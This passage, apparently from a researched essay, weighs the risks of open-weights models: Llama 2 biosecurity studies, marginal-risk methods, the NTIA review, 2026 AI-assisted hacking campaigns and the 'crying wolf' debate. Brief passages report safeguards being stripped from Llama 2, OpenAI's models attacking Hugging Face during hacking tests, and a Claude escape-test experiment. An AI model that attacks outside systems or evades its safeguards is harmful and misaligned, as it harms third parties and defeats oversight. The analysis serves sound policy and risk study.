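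Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open release does more harm than good, and then added, "Future models will." They did not conclude that Llama 2 was too dangerous to release, so the fact that it has caused no pandemic doesn't refute them. But their prediction about future models had no "might" or "could" and no date, so it is hard to say when anyone could refute it.

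They proposed making companies that release weights liable for catastrophes above a set level of deaths or damage, and requiring them to insure against it. They thought this would cost little for a model with no dangerous abilities. But it could amount to a ban if no insurer would cover a pandemic.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

The experiment compared a model with safeguards to one without, so it gave decent evidence that safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. It could not show whether Llama 2 made a terrorist's task easier, because no group used only an ordinary search engine. Participants could also search the web during the exercise, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

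The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) made this criticism in a long review, *Propaganda or Science*, after checking every reference on biological weapons in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn proposed that a study should show both that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is what stops them from making weapons. By analogy, anyone can learn the physics of an atomic bomb from textbooks, but refined uranium is much harder to obtain. If that is right, lacking Hall's "template" was never the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb.

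None of the studies passed. The one policy papers cited most often was an earlier exercise by some of the same researchers, in which students without scientific training questioned several chatbots. It had no comparison group either. 1a3orn added that the researchers had compiled their list for the Llama 2 experiment from public sources, so the information was already available to anyone who could find it.

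Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that language models matter because they make existing information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. 1a3orn replied that somebody could have written the same about Google if web search had been invented in 2020, and that few readers would have wanted to outlaw it. The reply shows that making information easier to find and understand cannot by itself justify a ban, but it leaves open how much easier language models make this, which only an experiment could settle.

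One of the researchers, posting as a_g, accepted much of the criticism. They agreed that a search-only group would have made the study considerably more rigorous. They also agreed that, without one, the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But they stood by the paper's claim about future models, which they expected to work like a cheap expert tutor.

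1a3orn also complained that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much of the research on AI risk, had funded most of the groups involved. Gopal and colleagues disclose this funding in their paper. The funding is a reason to ask why nobody had paid for a proper comparison, but the lack of one would be just as serious if the money had come from Meta.

1a3orn overstated the case in places too. The review treats the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models, but a footnote in the paper, which a reader quoted in reply, reads "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The paper recommended that developers assess each model and be willing to keep it closed. It explicitly made no prediction about how risky the next generation of models would be.

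Anthropic gave the warning with the clearest timeline. After its experts had spent more than 150 hours testing models, the company judged that the help a model without safeguards could give a bad actor was probably small but growing quickly. In 2023, it thought the risk could become real in two to three years (2025 or 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same. Anthropic did not publish the data behind this judgement, so 1a3orn considered it some evidence, but too little to base a policy on.

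What stops people from making weapons also remains in dispute. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessments wrongly assume a would-be attacker needs hands-on skills that nobody can put into words.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues turned this sort of criticism into a general method. They asked anyone who claims that open models increase a danger to do six things:

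1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that the hackathon study lacked four of the six steps, including an account of the existing risk and evidence of marginal risk. They stressed that such gaps do not make a study wrong, but they leave it insufficient to show that open models increase the danger. They also cited two experiments from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

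The method did not always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools. They stated that this judgement assumed better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where the harm was already plain and defences looked weak. Those images came from image generators, not from language models like Llama 2.

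One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta, so a reader who discounts the biosecurity studies because of their funding has reason to be a little wary here too. The method is hard to fault for assessing existing models, but it is less useful against warnings about models that don't exist yet, because step four requires evidence nobody can collect. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method could not cover unforeseen risks or determine whether a model's benefits outweigh its dangers.

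### Llama 3.1 and the American government's review

Meta continued to release stronger models, as its critics had expected. The largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, nearly six times as many as the largest Llama 2. The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community* puts downloads of Llama models at more than 300 million since early 2023. Meta later changed course. Willison noted that its 2026 model Muse Spark, the first since Llama 4 about a year earlier, ran only on the company's own service at launch.

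President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. NTIA compared the risks of open weights with those that AI posed anyway, and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of open weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

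NTIA did not find that the warnings were false, though supporters of open models could welcome this as a victory. It found that the evidence was not enough to "definitively determine" either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be appropriate, according to a passage quoted by FedScoop. It called measuring the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" and admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). Ngo, Barnett, and Gopal and colleagues had been worried about those future models.

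NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on what it found, while keeping the option to restrict some kinds of weights later. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence and close to OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor such systems. But any later restriction could apply only to weights not yet published, and people had already been downloading Llama 3.1 for a week.

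## What open-weights models have been used for since 2024

In July 2024 the NTIA advised the American government to gather evidence on open weights before restricting them. Much more evidence exists now, most of it about hacking, and the open models involved are mostly Chinese rather than Meta's.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented anyone making a biological or nuclear weapon with the help of an open-weights model. People have downloaded Llama models hundreds of millions of times, so if Llama 2 had been anything like the template for a nuclear bomb that Wendy Hall compared it to, there would probably be some sign of it by now. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because very few people want to start a pandemic and only one would need to succeed.

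The best experiment so far includes a comparison group, which the 2023 hackathon on pandemic agents lacked. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and language models, while the rest could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Three of the five tasks made up the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting the cells to produce a virus, here one that researchers use to deliver genes.

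Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This comparison is not very conclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with language models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of this group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful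 resource.

The trial tested only closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. These mid-2025 models were far more capable than Llama 2, so if they gave novices only modest help, Llama 2 is unlikely to have given them much. The trial is a poorer guide to the open models of late 2026, which are better than the ones it tested, and to what a trained biologist could do with them.

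The study also bears on the dispute over whether would-be attackers lack information or skill. Most participants failed at the full sequence even with excellent information, as 1a3orn would have expected. But more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had thought required a mentor. That result supports Brent and McKelvey, who think safety assessments exaggerate the need for hands-on skill.

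In 2023, Anthropic estimated that the biological risk from unprotected models could become real in 2025 or 2026, a period that is about to end. No known attack has followed, but Anthropic had predicted a serious risk, not an attack, and a risk can be real for years before anyone acts on it.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at the Chinese army's main research institute, the Academy of Military Science, had built a chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of the model to answer questions on military subjects. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said it had not authorised the work, but it could not take the weights back.

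The episode confirmed what critics had said about the weakness of licences, but it is poor evidence of military harm. The researchers had added only about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model, and did not say whether the army was using ChatBIT. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its head, Dario Amodei, said his main fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's. He thought it irrelevant whether such a government published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its own army.

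### Hackers and cheap open models

In 2026 the evidence changed more for hacking than for any other harm, and it changed late. In June the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued fixes at a record rate, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But an earlier Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), had described Chinese state-linked groups more than doubling their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI.

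In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns programs that let a language model use hacking tools to carry out a series of steps. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own defences. The NCSC thought attacks had become cheaper largely because these programs were widely available, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to models over the internet, so hackers had an alternative to open weights, and it is unclear from the quotation how many used each.

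The NCSC said ARTEX was the program attracting the most attention. A Chinese security engineer had published it for free in August, and it works with any language model. On 13 November, the FBI warned that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intruders had gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

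ARTEX is ordinary software, not a model, but like open model weights, it can't be recalled once people have copied it. Its author removed it from the internet in October, after other people had already copied and adapted it. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online.

The best-documented campaign involving an open-weights model is by a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the group used ARTEX AI agents with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. The targets included foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations, according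 to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), and the rest are known only to have been targeted. Trent's *ARTEX at Scale* (2026) reports that a person directed the whole operation and that, in one intrusion, the agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for planning alone. The price of a model matters a good deal when agents read that much text.

Both sides of the dispute over Llama can find support in the NCSC's account. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", that the tools gave hackers no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But it also said the programs worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, and it called this an uplift in capability. These statements are compatible because hackers can harm more people by using known methods faster and more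 widely. Marginal risk includes that extra harm as well as the harm from new kinds of crime.

The change also weakens Kapoor and colleagues' reassurance about software that finds security flaws, because they assumed the balance between attackers and defenders would stay much the same. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September 2026 that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defences.

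The two senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA in 2023 named the right sort of harm, since their worries included malware and fraud. But DeepSeek comes from a different company in another country, and nobody knows whether that company would have kept its weights private if Meta had.

### Tracing an attack to a model

CrowdStrike learned which model Vapor Panda had used partly because the hackers were careless. The group's control server intermittently exposed their tools and transcripts of what the agents had done. According to Trent, the group's second model, a commercial one, remains unidentified even with these records.

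When someone runs a model's weights on a private machine, the developer has no record of the requests, so investigators have only the victim's records. Those may show which passwords an intruder tried and which files they copied, but commands written by different models look much the same.

Investigators will therefore miss many crimes that involve open weights. They can also blame open weights for crimes that didn't depend on them. DeepSeek sells access to its models over the internet as well as publishing their weights, so a hacker who used DeepSeek did not necessarily run it privately. If Vapor Panda sent its requests to DeepSeek's own servers, the campaign would have worked just as well with a closed model from the same company.

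For now, attacks are easier to notice than to trace. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The NCSC found that the current programs are easy to detect because they are so noisy, but warned that future ones might be built for stealth.

### Sexual images and fraud

Official figures for sexual abuse imagery cover image and video generators, not language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Open generators suit offenders, who can remove the safeguards and work unobserved, but the count includes videos from any generator, open or closed.

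The figures support Kapoor and colleagues, who judged in 2024 that open image generators posed a considerable marginal risk. They also support part of the case Peter Park made at the time of the 2023 protest, when he mentioned non-consensual pornography. They are weak evidence that Meta was wrong to publish a text generator.

Fraud is even harder to attribute to open-weights models. The FBI's figure of $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 covers every kind of model, and a victim who notices that a criminal used AI has no way to tell which model it was. The total therefore doesn't show whether Park's forecast about fraud was right.

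### Benefits in research, cost and competition

The benefits are just as hard to count, because a company that runs a model on its own machines has no reason to report what it saves. The fullest recent statement of them is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry. Its signatories argue that universities and small companies can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, that customers keep control of their data and can change supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They give no figures, and many of them sell chips, computing or software that would be worth more if models were cheap.

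Amodei's agreement is more persuasive, because Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from fewer competitors. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The NCSC's complaint about cheap, capable models is also some evidence of the saving, since a low price attracts honest businesses as well as hackers.

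The benefits to research are easier to identify. Gopal and colleagues could show how cheaply someone can remove Llama 2's safeguards only because Meta had published the weights. But developers can also let outsiders study a model's inner workings without putting the weights online, as the researcher Neil Chowdhury pointed out in a suggestion that appears in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. This would keep part of the benefit, but the developer would decide which outsiders to admit, and the weights might still leak, as the first LLaMA's did.

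### The gap between open and closed models

The closer open models come to the best closed ones, the more good and harm they can do. By general measures they were a few months behind in 2026. Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in late January, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation cited by Lawfare found it competitive with Opus 4.5 on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July and ranked third on a broad index of ability, behind two closed American models, according to figures posted at Import AI. None of the 35 tests Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered hacking or biology.

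The gap between open and closed models looks wider on long, difficult tasks. In October the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, through 13 simulated multi-step attacks. It completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a larger gap on simulated networks than on short, separate hacking tasks, though it regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Clark describes a physics test in which a model must notice that the simulator it relies on is wrong. Only the newest closed models passed reliably, and open models failed altogether.

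An estimate of "a few months" therefore understates how far open models lag on the long, complicated tasks that a serious attack requires. It can also make the delay sound more protective than it is, because a few months is little time to fix the world's software.

Meta is no longer the leading publisher of open weights, and it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Companies can have commercial reasons to keep a model closed, so the launch does not show that Meta now shares its critics' fears. Meta still signed the industry letter, and Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that openness makes people safer, according to Zvi.

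### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Kimi K3 started the latest argument about open weights. Its performance shocked American companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Four days after those reports, on 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter supporting open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

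The signatories write that the risks of open weights are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. CrowdStrike was one of the signatories, and it published its findings on Vapor Panda three months later.

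They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", much as many critics of the 2023 warnings did. The rule makes sense for harms that grow gradually, such as automated hacking, but it works badly for a harm that might first appear as a catastrophe, because the weights would already be public by the time anyone had demonstrated it.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya added, in favour of openness, that keeping weights private had not kept models under control in the most instructive incident of that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

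Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. But he disputed the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Holly Elmore had demanded something similar in 2023.

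Other commentators thought the dangers people had warned of were only now arriving. Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst, compared the dispute with the one over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from large models, which he had opposed. Zvi quotes him as writing that many of the risks the bill addressed were now "manifestly happening". Ball wrote this before the NCSC reported any rise in attacks, when the best-known incident was the one at OpenAI, so the autumn's evidence on open models is better than the evidence he had.

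That evidence fits the later date, because the rise in AI-assisted attacks began about three years after Meta released Llama 2 and involved much stronger models and new software to direct them. It supports the warnings that people such as Matthew Barnett gave in 2023 about future open models, but not the claim that Llama 2 itself was fundamentally unsafe. Zvi, who still considers the most advanced open models unsafe, conceded that the level of ability at which they become dangerous had "proven higher than I expected". Richard Ngo had earlier urged the protesters to distinguish between Llama 2 and future open models.

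It is still uncertain how soon open models will match the best closed models at hacking. When Anthropic announced the closed model Claude Mythos in April 2026, it predicted that such hacking abilities would spread before long. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, by mtslive, counted three months and ten days from that prediction to Kimi K3. This was premature, because Kimi K3's high general ranking does not show that it could hack as well as Mythos. After Kimi K3 appeared, Zvi expected open models to reach that level "within a year", or by about summer 2027.

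## The search for failed predictions, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk, said their publicity might have been "too successful too soon". The post, "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage", predicted the crying-wolf accusation three months before Richard Ngo raised it with the protesters at Meta.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). They gave no probability or date and proposed no particular measure, so the fact that extinction has not happened does not prove them wrong. But people who heard the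 heads of AI companies talk about extinction could easily have assumed they meant soon.

The first critics of the statement objected mainly to its motives and priorities. Emily Bender wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft and wasted energy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They also noted that concern about extinction risk had become widespread that year, reaching Downing Street and a White House strategy document.

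The forum post said that AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. If so, the public would see many benefits and some of the harms that AI ethics researchers had described, but nothing close to extinction, and by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look "a bit silly". The post warned that the real danger might be just beginning then, and that leaders who remembered the earlier alarm might be harder to persuade. It advised advocates to say openly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and to cooperate with the ethics researchers, who would probably look right in five years.

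One reader replied that by 2033 AI would be doing such impressive things that few people would think the advocates had been wrong. The author called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected people to enjoy a useful and apparently harmless product and to blame "doomers" for slowing it down. The second reader was closer to the truth, since people made the accusation well before 2028, while AI was still improving quickly.

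### How the charge grew

On 22 December 2023 the technology site Techdirt published "2023: The Year of AI Panic". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which cites that article, covers much smaller worries than extinction. Its examples include New York City's schools blocking ChatGPT and a New York Times story by Kevin Roose about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that a company would normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but this one had led to one of the newspaper's most-read stories ever. Nearly two years after writing the story, Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem".

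Other critics focused on warnings of catastrophe. An opinion piece in Forbes presented the pause letter, the extinction statement and Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article as warnings that had not come true. In December 2024, critics answering a public request for failed predictions added GPT-2, along with some proposed limits that would have covered Llama 2. By then critics were treating the three episodes as a single story, although OpenAI had worried about fake news, the pause letter was about future systems, and many of Meta's critics feared misuse by criminals.

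The most senior official to make the charge was David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. The full post appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, pull ahead of its rivals and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He acknowledged that "this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen, who endorsed the post on his blog, liked OpenAI's new GPT-5 but thought it made both the destructive and the utopian extremes look less likely.

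Sacks had good evidence against anyone who expected one company to be far ahead of the others by 2025, but he did not name anyone who held that view. His argument also has little to do with the three older episodes. The pause letter criticized several laboratories for racing one another, which is roughly the situation Sacks celebrated. A close race in 2025 does not rule out a later take-off, because the theory concerns what happens once AI can do much of the work of improving AI.

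Later evidence only partly supports Sacks. By late 2026, no single company had left the rest behind, but METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI had begun to speed up the work of improving AI.

By November 2025 Sacks was making a different accusation, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind a $1 billion plot to turn the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Yann LeCun called it "intellectually dishonest" of Anthropic's Dario Amodei to warn about AGI while building it, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. These charges concern money and motives, so a list of failed predictions would not settle them.

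### An open call for debunked predictions

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer worried about AI risk, published the fullest reply to the crying-wolf accusation on her blog on 8 January 2025, seven months before Sacks's August post. Her essay, "Are AI safetyists crying wolf?", also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Hastings-Woodhouse first checked the investor Sarah Guo's remark that people had once feared trains and electricity as the end of the world. Searching mainly with Google and a chatbot, she found no one who had thought either would destroy humanity, though Victorian doctors did write about "railway madness", the idea that the speed and shaking of trains injured the brain. A better match was a 2008 lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a man in Hawaii thought might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that there was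 no danger, but Hastings-Woodhouse had looked for similar agreement among AI researchers and had not found it. This disagreement is a good answer to Guo, but it doesn't show that the worried researchers are right.

She then looked at five published examples of the accusation, including one by Roose and the Forbes piece. None cited a specific prediction that had failed. Some instead cited demands for regulation, treating them as predictions that disaster would follow without it. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and none of the replies met her standard.

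Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and she acknowledged that her followers leaned towards her side. She was not a neutral judge of the replies, since she wanted to help AI safety advocates become less vulnerable to the accusation. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also had her on its podcast to discuss her essays. Still, critics had good reason to send their best examples, and several replied, so the result counts as some evidence.

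Her search missed at least one prediction that came close to qualifying. In January 2024 the blogger 1a3orn had listed people and groups that wanted to restrict open models. One was Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He had called on the government to stop Meta from releasing Llama 2. According to 1a3orn, he also thought the release was more likely to do over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. The forecast names a model and puts figures on the harm, but it gives no date by which the harm should occur. Investigators can also seldom tell which model a fraudster used, so the prediction is hard to mark right or wrong.

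Her definition of crying wolf also excluded exaggeration about the present. In a comment on the essay, one of the researchers behind an experiment on Anthropic's model Claude complained about a Twitter account that campaigns on AI risk. The account had implied that the researchers caught the model trying to escape in the real world, when they had set up the situation as a test. Another reader thought the account's summary was fair. Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that the account sensationalised things but said she would not call this crying wolf, adding that "maybe my definition is too pedantic". It probably was, because someone who presents a laboratory test as a real escape has raised a false alarm in the everyday sense, even without making a prediction.

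### Limits at 10²³ operations

The replies that troubled her most were about proposed rules that would have applied to fairly weak models. Such rules often measure a model by its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

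*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published by the think tank The Future Society in September 2023, proposed a system of tiers for the European Union's AI Act. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it classed "Type II" models, which began at 10²³ operations, as capable of threatening humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their makers did not intend. Developers would have had to submit to outside audits and withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had released Llama 2, which was well above the threshold, ten weeks earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse called the threshold a mistake that contributed to the impression of crying wolf. She objected partly because developers had already deployed models that the proposal classed as possible threats to humanity.

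1a3orn's list shows that others besides The Future Society made such proposals. The table gives four of the proposals. MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

| Group | Where the rules would start | What they would require | Model over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ operations, 80 billion parameters or about 70% on MMLU | Duties that 1a3orn thought would in effect prevent open release | Llama 2 |
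| The Future Society | 10²³ operations or 68% on MMLU | Audits, strong security and the ability to withdraw the model | Llama 2 |
| Center for AI Policy, in a later and looser version | 3 × 10²⁴ operations or 85% on MMLU | No open release | Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates |
| PauseAI | 1 billion parameters, given as an example | Approval before training | GPT-2 |

PauseAI's example is the most striking, because the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had been online since 2019. 1a3orn concluded that "anti-open source" was a better name for these campaigners than "AI safety". Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, writing that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral and that the few whose proposals would rule out open weights treat this as collateral damage. Both can be right, since 1a3orn listed only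 some organisations and did not claim that all of them agreed. But a ban on publishing a model restricts developers just as much when it is a side effect as when it is the goal.

The worst example from the Twitter request concerned StopAI, a civil resistance group. People told Hastings-Woodhouse that its website had once claimed every model above 10²³ operations risked sudden extinction and demanded that developers delete them all, and that the group later removed the claim. She could not confirm this but said it wouldn't surprise her. 1a3orn had attributed a similar demand to a group of that name a year earlier. Stop AI's own proposal instead asks for a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. Even sympathetic readers of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* wished the group would stop saying extinction was more than 99% likely. If the account of its old website is accurate, StopAI did raise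 a baseless alarm about models people were already using. Hastings-Woodhouse asked critics not to judge the whole movement by its fringe, which is fair, though The Future Society and the Center for AI Safety were not on the fringe.

### Whether a strict rule implies a prediction

Her defence of these groups depends on the difference between a precautionary proposal and a forecast. The best evidence for it is a submission that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sent to the American government during its review of open weights. MIRI wanted developers to publish weights only if they could be confident that the weights would not cause significant harm. Yet it wrote that current systems were probably "not powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm", and that their value to researchers was a reason to make them more open. It wanted to set a precedent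 before dangerous models existed. It would be unfair to read this as a prediction that the models of 2024 would cause a catastrophe.

Other reasons to set a threshold below the point of danger are that officials need time to learn how to test models and that better training methods let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The Center for AI Safety said its threshold would have to change over time because of such improvements in training.

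Supporting a strict rule still implies a belief about risk. Suppose the rule would cost $1 billion and would reliably prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. It is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above one in a thousand. Someone who supports it may think the disaster very unlikely, so a decade without one would not prove them wrong. But they cannot also say the chance is one in a million, because the rule would then cost a thousand times the harm it could be expected to prevent.

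This reasoning fails when the disaster is extinction. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it justifies almost any rule, so the size of the loss cannot explain why a group chose 10²³ operations over 10²⁵. The obvious reason to choose a particular level is that danger might begin around there. The Future Society set requirements in proportion to a model's "risk potential", and used compute to approximate how general a model's abilities were, which it thought predicted risk quite well. By its own account, then, it set strict rules at 10²³ because it judged models above that level to be risky.

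The European Union now uses the same number, 10²³ operations, for a much milder purpose. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Under the guidelines in the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it. Developers of these models mostly have transparency and copyright duties. Stricter safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that starts at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher. The Commission says this higher threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day. Llama 2 falls between the two thresholds, and few people would interpret a duty to describe its training data as a prediction of disaster.

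Hastings-Woodhouse's distinction is therefore sound, but it protects some groups much better than others. If nothing happens, a demand for harsh measures at a low compute threshold is not a failed prediction, but it can show that its author misjudged the risk. Compute is also a rough guide to danger. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, argued that Europe's thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as techniques change. A threshold can therefore become too strict or too lax even if the people who set it judged the models of the time correctly.

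### Warnings without dates, and one with a deadline

Many replies to the open call named Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly refused to say when he expects a catastrophe. Hastings-Woodhouse could not decide whether this was to his credit or a "ginormous cop-out". She accepted that people have every right to distrust a prediction of disaster that can be postponed indefinitely. But she also thought that AI might improve itself too suddenly for anyone to give a date, and cited a 2023 survey in which 53% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of such rapid self-improvement. If those researchers are right, people could not tell an honest warning from an empty one until it was too late.

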